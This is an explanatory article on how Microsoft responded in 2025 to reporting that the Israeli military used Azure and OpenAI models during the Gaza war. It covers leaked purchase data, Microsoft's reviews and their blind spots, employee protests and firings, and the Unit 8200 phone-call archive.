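# Microsoft's responses to reporting on Israeli military use of Azure and OpenAI models

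## January and February 2025: what the first reports said, and Microsoft's silence

In 2025 several news organisations reported, from leaked documents and interviews, that the Israeli military had sharply increased its use of Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, during the war in Gaza. They reported a similar increase in its use of AI models that Microsoft sells on Azure on behalf of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft at first declined to comment. On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian reported that an intelligence unit kept a mass archive of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report and was disabling some services to the Israel Ministry of Defense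 (IMOD). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, closed the inquiry with a list of changes to the company's procedures, while IMOD remained a customer.

### How a military buys OpenAI models through Azure

Azure customers store data and run programs on Microsoft's servers, and pay for what they use. *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers* (Grim and Ahmed, 2025) explains that storage and processing power were long the core of the business, and that Microsoft added OpenAI's large language models after investing billions of dollars in the company. These models are trained on huge quantities of text and can write, summarise, translate and answer questions. GPT-4, the model that figures most in this story, also powered ChatGPT.

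Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD) is the contracting customer, but Grim and Ahmed describe it as an umbrella account under which individual military units buy services with their own budgets.

A military unit can use GPT-4 through Azure without dealing with OpenAI. According to the documentation in force in late 2024, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft hosts the models on its own servers, and OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts or the models' responses. When The Intercept (2024) asked about possible Pentagon use of OpenAI's image generator, Microsoft answered that any OpenAI tool bought under a Microsoft contract would fall under Microsoft's usage policies.

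Microsoft can see more than OpenAI can, though still not very much. It meters consumption for billing, so it knows which account used which service and how heavily. By default, the Azure service kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that Microsoft could look for abuse, and its employees could read only those that an automated system had flagged. Customers with sensitive data could apply for an exemption. If Microsoft agreed, it stored no prompts or answers, so its employees could not review them. Under the rules as they stand in 2026, Microsoft may continue automated review even then. The reporters did not establish whether IMOD held such an exemption. Microsoft has said that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what IMOD does in government clouds that other companies supply.

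### The January investigation

On 23 January 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. They worked from commercial records of the defence ministry and files of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, some of which Drop Site News had obtained and shared. Drop Site published its own story by Grim and Ahmed the same day.

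The most widely repeated figures were for growth in the Israeli army's use of AI. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that the army's consumption of Azure's AI services in October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and the war began, was seven times that of the month before. By March 2024 it was 64 times higher. Consumption of GPT-4, which the army had started buying in August 2023, rose to 20 times its pre-war level. Over the first year of the war, translation made up about half of the average monthly AI consumption and GPT-4 about a quarter. The rest included speech-to-text and document analysis tools.

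Between October 2023 and June 2024, the ministry also paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support, or roughly $525 an hour. Grim and Ahmed found further projects worth $30 million under consideration in 2024. Dozens of units bought support in which Microsoft's experts join the customer's team.

This is good evidence of who bought what, but much weaker evidence of how the buyers used it, as the reporters acknowledged. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Revealed*, the Guardian's version of the story, wrote that it was not clear how the military used OpenAI's models or whether they had any role in combat or intelligence. A unit's name on the customer list can also mislead. Ofek, an air force unit that manages databases of potential targets for air strikes, is on the list, but Davies and Abraham report it using Microsoft's communications and messaging software during the offensive, not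 software for choosing targets. The documents are more informative about "Rolling Stone", the system Israeli security forces use to manage the population registry and the movement of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, because they link Microsoft's technology to a known function.

About a third of the purchases were meant for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet or other public networks. +972 Magazine took this as a sign that the military may have used the tools for combat and intelligence, not only for logistics or office work. That is a fair inference, since armies tend to isolate their most sensitive systems, but the reporters could not tell whether GPT-4 ran on the isolated systems.

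The reporters had to rely on sources to learn what the purchases were for. Two sources in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency, said that the Military Intelligence Directorate had bought storage and AI services from Azure to gather intelligence. An officer who had worked with Azure staff before the war described meetings at an army base about building a system on Microsoft's cloud to monitor Palestinians. Seven sources in the ministry, the army and the arms industry said that the military had come to depend on civilian cloud companies for its operations in Gaza.

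The investigation did not name these sources, but one officer had already said some of this in public. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the army's central computing unit, told a conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024 that the ground invasion had overwhelmed the army's own systems and that the army had gone to "the civilian world" for more capacity. She credited the cloud companies with "very significant operational effectiveness". She did not name them, but her slides showed the logos of Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services.

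### The Associated Press investigation

The Associated Press (AP) published its own findings on 18 February in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). The article reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence had reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024. The data the military kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and its use of those servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

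A longer text of the same investigation, the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, sets out the evidence. The AP's journalists reviewed internal company data and documents, including the terms of a three-year, $133 million contract that Microsoft and the ministry began in 2021. According to one document, the contract made the ministry Microsoft's largest military customer after the United States. The service agreements listed at least 635 subscriptions, or Azure customer accounts, under the names of divisions, units, bases or project code words. The journalists also interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and more than a dozen current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously.

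The AP's main addition was a description by one of the intelligence officers of how the military used Azure. He said that the military used Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls, texts and audio messages, which it transcribed and translated. He used Azure to search the resulting text. It could find a conversation between two people inside a 50-page document, or passages in which people gave each other directions. Analysts could then check what they found against the military's in-house targeting systems, for instance to pinpoint a location. They could also start with information from those systems and check it against the material in Azure.

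One of the military's in-house systems, Gospel, suggests strike targets from digitised intelligence, and another, Lavender, scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. According to the officer, Azure operates alongside these systems and exchanges information with them. Neither investigation produced a document showing that Microsoft's or OpenAI's products ran inside them, and Grim and Ahmed wrote that it was not known which companies had powered Lavender.

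### What the growth figures can and cannot show

The reported increases of 64 times and nearly 200 times both refer to March 2024, and both can be right. The 64-fold figure, reported in January, comes from the ministry's and the subsidiary's records and compares monthly consumption of Azure's machine-learning tools with September 2023. The AP used internal company data on the use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence and compared March with the level before the week leading up to 7 October. A baseline a third as high would account for the difference, and use of a newly bought service can easily vary that much from one week to the next.

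The storage figures differ for similar reasons. +972 Magazine compared the average of the first six months of the war with the four months before it and found a rise of 60 per cent. Grim and Ahmed measured from June 2023 to April 2024 and found a rise of more than 155 per cent. The AP reported that storage had doubled by July 2024, but its wording leaves the starting date unclear.

These multiples don't give quantities, because none of the reporters published the starting figure for AI use. A monthly bill that rises from $1,000 to $64,000 grows by the same multiple as one that rises from $1 million to $64 million. The starting figure for GPT-4 was probably small, because the army had been buying it for only about two months when the war began. The absolute figures that were published, the $133 million contract and the 13.6 petabytes, cover far more than AI. Grim and Ahmed could not determine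 from their documents the total size of the ministry's business with Microsoft.

Even a complete set of bills would not show what the army used the services for, because it can use the same translation service for an intercepted phone call and a supplier's manual.

### Errors in translation, and the military's defence

If the officer's account is right, mistakes in transcription and translation could have lethal results. An intercepted call is transcribed, then translated from Arabic to Hebrew, and a transcription error carries over into the translation. Mednick and colleagues noted that such models usually work best in English. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, can produce text that no one said, including violent rhetoric. The data the AP saw did not identify which OpenAI models the military used, so nobody has shown that Whisper was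 among them.

+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025, quotes a lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the leader of the military's language-model project. Sayedoff said existing models could handle only standard Arabic, the language of news and formal writing, and not the dialects people speak. Unit 8200 therefore began training its own large model on intercepted conversations. It already had smaller models that transcribed and translated spoken Arabic.

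One intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, and that the system had once misidentified a list of high-school students as potential militants. He did not say whether the software at fault was Microsoft's or the military's own.

The AP ran into the same difficulty with an Israeli air strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023, which killed three girls and their grandmother in a car. A source familiar with the strike confirmed that it was a mistake. An intelligence officer said that AI had helped pinpoint all targets in the previous three years, but that the error could have occurred at any point, from faulty earlier information to choosing the wrong vehicle. The military denied using AI during the strike itself and would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

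The Israeli military's general defence is that people make the decisions. It told the AP that analysts use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, then independently examine those targets with high-ranking officers, weighing the military advantage against the harm to civilians. An Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. The military said the tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy". It declined to answer detailed questions about American commercial products.

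The protection the review gives depends on how officers carry it out. Checking a translation against the original audio is an extra step. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the AP that approving a single strike used to take a team of up to 20 people a day or more, and that with AI the military approves hundreds a week. He said some officers might be afraid to go against the machine and be wrong. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which the British defence institute RUSI wrote in mid-2024, concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy.

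The military had also said in August 2024 that it does not transfer classified information to civilian providers. That is hard to reconcile with what the intelligence officer told the AP, unless the work he described took place on the military's own isolated networks. The purchases for air-gapped systems make that possible, but the reporting does not show whether it did.

### OpenAI's reply and its change of policy

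OpenAI answered the January reporters with one sentence: "OpenAI does not have a partnership with the IDF," meaning the Israel Defense Forces. It did not respond to questions about what it knew of the military's use of its products. Its statement is consistent with how Azure works, since the military's contract was with Microsoft. OpenAI gave the same kind of answer when The Intercept (2024) asked about purchases by the US military's Africa Command, and referred the questions to Microsoft. According to +972 Magazine's March article, OpenAI had once rejected Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model and refused to let the unit build it into an offline system. The army later bought OpenAI's model through Azure.

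Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the revised policies dropped "military and warfare". They still banned using the service to harm people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the old wording allowed this. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as its tools did not directly involve weapons development.

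Davies and Abraham noted that the Israeli military's use of OpenAI products began to rise around the time of the change. The timing suggests a link, but the change probably wasn't what first allowed the sales. The army had been buying GPT-4 since August 2023, while the ban was still in place, and Microsoft said its own policies applied to such sales.

OpenAI has since moved much further towards military work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows its models to be used on the Pentagon's classified systems and rules out mass domestic surveillance. That limit covers "U.S. persons and nationals", broadly citizens and lawful permanent residents, but not other civilians. The company's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require OpenAI's approval for any national security or intelligence use and for platforms that give third parties direct access to its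 models. The policies do not mention Azure.

### Microsoft's silence

Microsoft did not respond to +972 Magazine and declined to comment to the Guardian or to the AP, which had sent it a detailed list of written questions. In a 2024 post addressed to defence and intelligence professionals, the company had promoted its OpenAI service as a tool for analysing terrain maps and translating speech and text, promising "greater speed, accuracy, and efficiency". The AP found that Microsoft's 40-page Responsible AI Transparency Report for the same year did not mention its military contracts. Microsoft issued a statement on 15 May, nearly three months after the AP's investigation. Fortune reported that it appeared to be the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

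## March to July 2025: the first review and the statement that no evidence of harm was found

### Protests before the statement

While Microsoft declined to answer reporters' questions, some of its employees took up the issue. No Azure for Apartheid, a group founded in 2024 and made up of current and former Microsoft workers, wanted the company to end all Azure contracts and partnerships with the Israeli military and government. According to Nolan's *Microsoft employee shouts over Satya Nadella’s keynote* (2025), the group also wanted Microsoft to disclose all its ties to the Israeli state, military and technology industry, and to conduct a transparent, independent audit of its contracts and investments.

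In October 2024 Microsoft dismissed two employees who organised an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza, citing breaches of internal policy. One of them, Hossam Nasr, is an organiser of the group. In February 2025 Microsoft ejected five employees from a meeting with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, for protesting against the contracts. On 20 March a current and a former employee shouted down the company's president, Brad Smith, and its former chief executive Steve Ballmer at an event in Seattle, according to *Microsoft faces growing unrest over role in Israel’s war on Gaza* (2025), a Guardian article that the academic association AURDIP reposted.

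The most public protest so far came on 4 April, at Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration. Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer, walked towards the stage while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, was speaking on a live stream. She shouted that Microsoft "sells AI weapons to the Israeli military" and that it was powering a genocide. Suleyman replied, "Thank you for your protest, I hear you." She kept shouting until security escorted her out. A second employee, Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted the event later.

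*Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that in a termination letter the next Monday, Microsoft accused Aboussad of misconduct "designed to gain notoriety and cause maximum disruption". The company said she could have raised her concerns confidentially with a manager, but had instead made "hostile, unprovoked, and highly inappropriate accusations" against Suleyman and the company. No Azure for Apartheid said Microsoft had fired both women. Microsoft said Agrawal had already resigned, and that it had only brought her last day forward from 11 April to 7 April. In a public statement, it said it offered "many avenues for all voices to be heard" but asked employees not to disrupt the business.

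Aboussad's accusation went further than the published evidence. The January and February investigations had documented sales of general-purpose cloud and AI services, and sources had described intelligence officers using them. Neither investigation showed Microsoft selling weapons. In parts of its 15 May statement, Microsoft answered the protesters' broadest charges more directly than it answered the reporters' findings.

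### What Microsoft confirmed

Microsoft published the statement unsigned on its corporate blog. The company confirmed that it sold software, professional services, and Azure cloud and AI tools, including translation, to IMOD. It also said it worked with the Israeli government to protect the country's "national cyberspace against external threats". The statement gave no quantities, prices or dates, and it did not mention OpenAI or GPT-4.

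Microsoft described its dealings with IMOD as "a standard commercial relationship". The AP had reported, in the version that the Irish Examiner carried, that Microsoft classed the Israeli military as an "S500" client, a label for its most important customers, who get top priority. At least nine employees in Israel worked on the account, including a senior executive who had served for 14 years in Unit 8200 and a former head of IT for military intelligence. The contract itself may have been standard, but a dedicated team probably learns more about what a customer is doing than Microsoft's description suggests.

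By "standard", Microsoft seems to have meant mainly that IMOD had to follow the same rules as its other customers, including the Acceptable Use Policy and the AI Code of Conduct. These require human oversight and access controls. They also, in Microsoft's summary, forbid customers to use Azure or its AI tools to inflict "harm on individuals or organizations" or to affect people in ways the law prohibits.

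Read literally, the ban on inflicting harm would rule out any use in an air strike, lawful or not. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) summarised the rules more narrowly, as a ban on inflicting harm in ways the law prohibits. On that reading, the military could use Azure to help plan a strike that was legal under the laws of war without breaking the rules. Microsoft did not say which reading its reviewers had applied, or whether they would have counted it as harm if a translated phone call had helped to choose a target. Without knowing this, it is hard to tell what the finding that IMOD had broken no rules means.

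### Emergency help after 7 October

Microsoft also disclosed that in the weeks after the Hamas attack it had given the Israeli government "limited emergency support" to help rescue the more than 250 hostages Hamas had taken. The earlier reports had not disclosed this support, which included special access to Microsoft's technology beyond the terms of its commercial agreements. Microsoft said it had supervised the help closely, approved some requests and refused others, and tried to save hostages while "honoring the privacy and other rights of civilians in Gaza".

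Microsoft must have known something about what the Israeli government wanted to do with the technology if it refused some requests on principle. It therefore probably knew more about the purpose of these requests than about everyday use of Azure. It did not say what it had supplied, how many requests it had received or why it had refused some of them. Biesecker and colleagues asked for details of the help and of the steps taken to protect Palestinians' rights, but Microsoft did not answer.

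They also pointed out that hostage rescues could harm civilians. An operation in Rafah in February 2024 freed two hostages and killed 60 Palestinians, and a raid on the Nuseirat refugee camp that June freed four and killed at least 274. Nothing published links Microsoft's emergency help to either raid, and both took place months after the period Microsoft described.

### What the review could find

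Microsoft said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in the conflict in Gaza. It based this on an internal review and "additional fact-finding" by an outside firm, which together involved interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents.

Microsoft did not name the firm or publish its report. It would not say whether it or the firm had consulted the Israeli military. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (2025), a briefing for shareholders by the campaign group Ekō and three investor advocacy groups, points out that Microsoft also did not disclose which staff the reviewers had spoken to, how far they had relied on those employees' assurances, what data they had examined or how they had defined civilian harm.

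The statement names two areas the reviews did not cover. The first is how customers use Microsoft's software on their own servers and devices, which Microsoft cannot see. This gap may be large, because about a third of the purchases in the January records were for air-gapped systems, and Microsoft would have had little or no view of those. The second is IMOD's government cloud operations, which other companies support and Microsoft also cannot see. Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government and military under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus.

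The first review probably had a third gap, which was that reviewers could not see the content customers kept in Azure. In a September 2025 memo to employees, published in Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military* (2025), Smith wrote that the company does not open customers' content "in this type of investigation". If the first review followed the same rule, the reviewers could have seen that a unit was using a lot of translation, but not what it was translating. Microsoft did not mention this limit in May.

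The weight of the review's finding of no evidence depends on how likely it was to detect harmful use if such use had occurred. Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that the military did or did not use Microsoft's technology to harm people. If the review had a 90 per cent chance of detecting such use, finding no evidence should lower the reader's estimate from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it had a 20 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent.

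These numbers are invented, and Microsoft published too little for anyone to work out the real ones. But the chance of detection must have varied a lot between settings. Where Microsoft's engineers had worked alongside a military unit, the reviewers might well have learned what the unit was doing from the engineers' emails and memories. Where officers used Azure without help, the reviewers would mostly have had billing records. The reviews provide no evidence either way about the military's own servers or other companies' clouds.

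The statement therefore supports only the conclusion that the reviewers, from the employees and documents they consulted, did not conclude that the military had used Microsoft's products to harm people. It doesn't establish that no such use took place. The blind spots may not be the only reason the reviewers found nothing, since a second review in September found support for parts of the Guardian's surveillance report in Microsoft's own business records.

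### The statement and the AP's report

The statement answered only some of what the AP had reported in February.

| What the AP reported in February | What Microsoft said on 15 May |
|---|---|
| The military bought cloud and AI services from Microsoft | Microsoft confirmed this |
| It bought OpenAI models through Azure | Microsoft did not mention OpenAI |
| Its use of AI rose to nearly 200 times the pre-war level | Microsoft gave no figures |
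| It used Azure to transcribe, translate and search material from mass surveillance | Microsoft confirmed selling translation, but did not say what the military translated |
| Analysts checked this material against the military's own targeting systems | Microsoft said it had not created or provided software for such operations, but did not discuss exchanges of data with Azure |
| Wrong machine translations had led to targeting mistakes | Microsoft did not address this |

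Microsoft said that militaries typically use their own software or that of defence suppliers for the kinds of surveillance and operations that worried its employees. This is compatible with the AP's account, which had described the targeting systems as the military's own and said that analysts used them alongside Azure. Microsoft could have supplied an important step in the work without having any part in building the targeting software.

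In May Microsoft discussed its rules in terms of harm. Its biggest omission was not saying whether storing or processing intercepted calls from a whole population would break those rules. In August, after the Guardian's report on the phone-call archive, Microsoft said that its standard terms prohibit using Azure to store phone calls obtained through "broad or mass surveillance of civilians". By that standard, the officer's account in February already described a likely breach. The later allegations made the same basic claim in much more detail, which gave investigators more to check.

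Microsoft declined to comment further the day after it published the statement. It again declined to answer the AP's questions about how its AI models had helped the military translate, sort and analyse intelligence used to select targets.

### How people received the statement

Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, had long called on American technology companies to be more open about their military contracts. She welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but found Microsoft's statement hard to reconcile with what was happening in Gaza. She said it left many questions unanswered, including how the Israeli military was using Microsoft's services and AI models on its own government servers.

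Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was struck by how clearly Microsoft had set out its standards. She said that a company was now "dictating terms of use" to a government in the middle of a war, and compared it to a tank manufacturer telling a country what it may use its tanks for. Such terms are hard to enforce when a company can't see how its products are used, and Microsoft had just explained that it could not see much of what IMOD did.

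No Azure for Apartheid called for the full report. Nasr told the AP that the statement was a "PR stunt" meant to repair Microsoft's image, not to address its workers' concerns. He also accused the company of contradicting itself by claiming that its technology was not harming people in Gaza while admitting that it did not know how the military used the technology on its own servers. Microsoft had said only that it had found no evidence of harm, which is consistent with not knowing. But many readers were likely to take the statement as a denial, and Nolan's article describes it as one.

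Nasr also argued that there was no ethical way to sell technology to an army "plausibly accused of genocide", whose leaders the International Criminal Court wanted for war crimes. Microsoft had reviewed whether IMOD followed the rules, but no review could have answered this objection, because Nasr considered selling to IMOD wrong even if it had followed them.

### The Build conference and the email filter

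On 19 May, four days after the statement, Microsoft opened Build, its annual developer conference, in Seattle. Joe Lopez, a software engineer at the company, interrupted Nadella's opening speech and shouted that Nadella should show how Azure powered Israeli war crimes. A former Google employee joined the protest. Over the following days, protesters disrupted at least three talks by executives, and Microsoft briefly cut the sound on one live stream.

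Lopez then emailed many colleagues to explain why he had done it. He wrote that he was "shocked by the silence of our leadership" after earlier protests, and called its denial that Azure was being used to target or harm civilians in Gaza a "bold-faced lie". He argued that any data stored in the cloud, much of it probably from illegal mass surveillance, could be used to justify attacks. He offered no new evidence for this prediction.

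Microsoft fired Lopez. Fortune's *Microsoft fires worker who protested company’s deal with Israeli military* (2025) gives only his side of the dismissal. The group said that he had received a termination letter but could not open it, and Microsoft did not respond to requests for comment on the protests. The company told Nolan that it supported "the right to peaceful assembly" and asked people to exercise it respectfully.

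That week employees noticed that emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" were arriving hours late or not at all. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw confirmed to The Intercept (2025) that the company had acted to reduce political emails. He said people had sent such messages to tens of thousands of employees over the previous days, and that Microsoft had a separate forum for those who had chosen to discuss political issues. *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’* (Nolan, 2025) reports much the same explanation.

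The filter went well beyond the reasonable aim of stopping unwanted mass emails. The Intercept, which reviewed internal communications and employees' test messages, reported that it affected every email mentioning Palestine, not just those with many recipients. Emails containing "Palestinian" or a misspelling of "Palestine" got through, as did emails mentioning Israel. In April Microsoft had told Aboussad to raise her concerns privately with a manager, but if an employee now tried to do so by email and used the word "Gaza", the message might never have arrived.

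### The shareholders' proposal

On 1 July 2025 a group of shareholders led by the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, also filed a proposal for a vote at Microsoft's annual meeting later that year. AFSC's *Unprecedented investor action demands Microsoft answer for reported involvement in Gaza genocide* (2025), a press release from a Quaker organisation, reports at least 60 filers, and the later shareholders' briefing reports 59. The filers together held more than $80 million in shares, about 0.002 per cent of a company then worth roughly $3.8 trillion. But proposals can win votes from many shareholders who did not file them. In 2024 a proposal about Microsoft's data centres in Saudi Arabia and other countries with human rights problems won a third of the votes.

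The new proposal asked Microsoft to report publicly on how well its human rights due diligence worked, meaning its continuing efforts to find, prevent and reduce harm to human rights linked to its business. The shareholders particularly wanted to know whether customers such as militaries were using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war. This question was broader than the one Microsoft had answered in May because it concerned the company's ability to detect misuse by any customer.

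The shareholders had reason to doubt that ability. In 2023 the law firm Foley Hoag assessed Microsoft's sales to American police and immigration agencies, at Microsoft's request and in response to an earlier shareholder proposal. It found no direct evidence that Microsoft's products had caused or contributed to human rights harm, but it found that Microsoft's teams did not usually follow a formal process for identifying human rights risks. It also recommended that Microsoft consider assessing its relationships with military agencies. According to the briefing, Microsoft had asked Foley Hoag to leave military customers out of the assessment, and by October 2025 it had not publicly confirmed carrying out a separate assessment of them.

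## August and September 2025: the phone-call archive and the decision to disable services

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. The reporters had internal Microsoft files and had interviewed 11 people from the company and from Israeli military intelligence. An intelligence officer had told the AP in February that the military used Azure to compile intercepted calls. The new investigation also reported when the project began, who had agreed to it and which countries the data was stored in. Microsoft could check those details against its own records.

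### How the archive worked

According to The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'*, the project grew out of a meeting between Nadella and Yossi Sariel at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle in late 2021. Sariel commanded Unit 8200 from early 2021 until late 2024. He had greatly expanded the interception of Palestinian communications after a wave of attacks in 2015 by young Palestinians, many of them unknown to the security services. An officer who worked for him described the aim as "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit lacked the servers for this. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the unit could store the calls of only tens of thousands of people, whom it classed as suspects.

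In early 2022, engineers from Microsoft and the unit, who were in daily contact, designed a segregated area within Azure with extra layers of security. The system began operating that year. Officers described its intended scale with the slogan "a million calls an hour". The reporters put the volume at millions of calls a day but published no exact count.

The unit typically kept calls for about a month but could keep them longer. Officers who became interested in someone could listen to that person's calls from weeks earlier, whereas previously they had to choose their targets in advance. The archive included Palestinians' calls to Israeli and foreign numbers, so it also contained recordings of people outside Gaza and the West Bank.

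Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped officers prepare air strikes. One said that before a strike on someone in a crowded area, officers would examine calls made by people nearby. It is unclear from the published account whether they did this to locate the target or to estimate the danger to civilians. The unit first used the system in the West Bank, where, one source said, officers searched it for an "excuse" when they wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason. Sources also reported claims within the unit that officers had used the material for blackmail, or to justify a killing afterwards.

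Several sources insisted that the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer told +972 Magazine that it was reassuring to know the system would pick up someone saying he wanted to become a martyr. The system did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and neither outlet described a specific attack it had stopped. But the accounts of lives saved and of harm done both rest on anonymous testimony from people who knew the work, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss only one of them for being anonymous. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians whether or not it prevents attacks.

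### What the storage figures mean

The leaked files suggest that Azure servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, which the reporters equated to about 200 million hours of audio. Servers in Ireland and Israel held smaller amounts.

That conversion works out at 57.5 megabytes an hour, or roughly 128 kilobits a second, which is a common rate for music files. A traditional digital phone line carries speech at 64 kilobits a second, and many mobile networks carry it at around 12. If the unit stored calls at those rates, the same space would hold at least twice as many hours. The 200 million hours are therefore only an illustration of scale.

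The conversion also treats all the data as audio. Dozens of Israeli military units use Azure, and the reporters could not tell how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200. In September the Guardian's sources separately estimated the intercepted calls alone at up to 8,000 terabytes (reported in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*).

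The slogan's million calls an hour comes to 720 million calls in a 30-day month. Even the lower figure of 8,000 terabytes would allow about 11 megabytes for each call, enough for eleven and a half minutes of audio at 128 kilobits a second. The goal was therefore feasible, but this doesn't show that the unit reached it.

### What Microsoft knew

Microsoft did not deny that Unit 8200 was a customer. It denied knowing what the unit stored.

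| Question | What the leaked files and sources suggest | What Microsoft said |
|---|---|---|
| Did Nadella support the project? | A record of the 2021 meeting has him suggesting that the unit start with certain workloads and move gradually towards 70 per cent of its data | He attended only the last ten minutes and did not give the project his personal support |
| What did Sariel tell Microsoft's executives? | He spoke of "sensitive workloads" of secret data, apparently without mentioning phone calls | Nobody discussed the content of the data |
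| What did the engineers know? | They understood that the data would include raw intelligence, including audio files | Microsoft had "no information" about the kind of data |
| What did staff in Israel know? | Some, including Unit 8200 veterans, appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve | Microsoft was not aware that anyone was using its services to collect civilians' calls |
| What was the work for? | Moving intelligence into a segregated part of Azure | Cybersecurity, and testing how well Azure protected data |

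The two accounts of Nadella's role are partly compatible. A chief executive could encourage an intelligence agency to move most of its data to his company's servers without asking what the data was. The denial that he supported the project is harder to reconcile with the record, according to which he also said that Microsoft would provide resources.

The accounts conflict more sharply over what Microsoft's engineers knew. One source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because the unit had told Microsoft that it was running out of space and that the files were audio. If the source is right, some Microsoft employees had a good idea of what a signals intelligence unit was storing, even if headquarters did not. Microsoft's denials are easier to believe if they cover only what its senior executives in the United States knew.

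A senior Microsoft source also told The Guardian that the company had instructed Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. This suggests that someone at Microsoft thought such use was a real possibility.

After publication, the Israeli military issued a broader denial than Microsoft's, saying that it did not work with Microsoft on storing or processing data and had not done so in the past. Taken literally, this contradicts both the leaked files and Microsoft's confirmation in May that it sold cloud services and translation to the ministry. The Guardian's *Microsoft investigates Israeli military's use of Azure cloud storage* (2025) reported that the statement surprised Microsoft's leaders, because the storage contracts were not secret. The military may have meant only that Microsoft's staff did not handle the data.

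### The Covington review

Within days of the investigation, senior executives in the United States began to doubt what colleagues in Israel had told them. The Guardian reported on 9 August that the first review had relied partly on assurances from Israel-based staff, and that executives could not verify some of the information. They wondered whether some employees were more loyal to the military than to Microsoft. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had said online that they had served in the unit or were reservists in it. The assurances therefore needed independent checking, though none of this proves that anyone misled the reviewers.

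On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an unnamed consulting firm. Microsoft said the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations", and it promised to publish the review's factual findings, though it had not released the first review's report. The review was less independent than newspapers' use of the word "external" might suggest, because Covington worked for Microsoft, which later described the review as an internal investigation directed by lawyers.

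No Azure for Apartheid saw the review as another way to delay meeting its demands, according to Davies and Abraham's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (2025). The group wanted Microsoft to end all ties with the Israeli military, whatever Covington found.

### The August protests

The following week the group occupied a plaza at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle. Police arrested 18 people according to Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025), or 20 according to GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith reclaims his office to address infiltration*. On 24 August protesters in kayaks gathered off the waterside homes of Smith and Nadella. Activists also demonstrated outside Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands.

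On 26 August, seven people occupied Smith's office and refused to leave, and police removed and arrested them. Two were Microsoft employees and one had worked for Google. Smith said they had hidden phones under the furniture as crude listening devices. Microsoft dismissed four employees that week. The group disputed parts of the company's account of the occupation. Smith also confirmed that a member of Microsoft's security staff had emailed the FBI in April to ask what it knew about planned protests.

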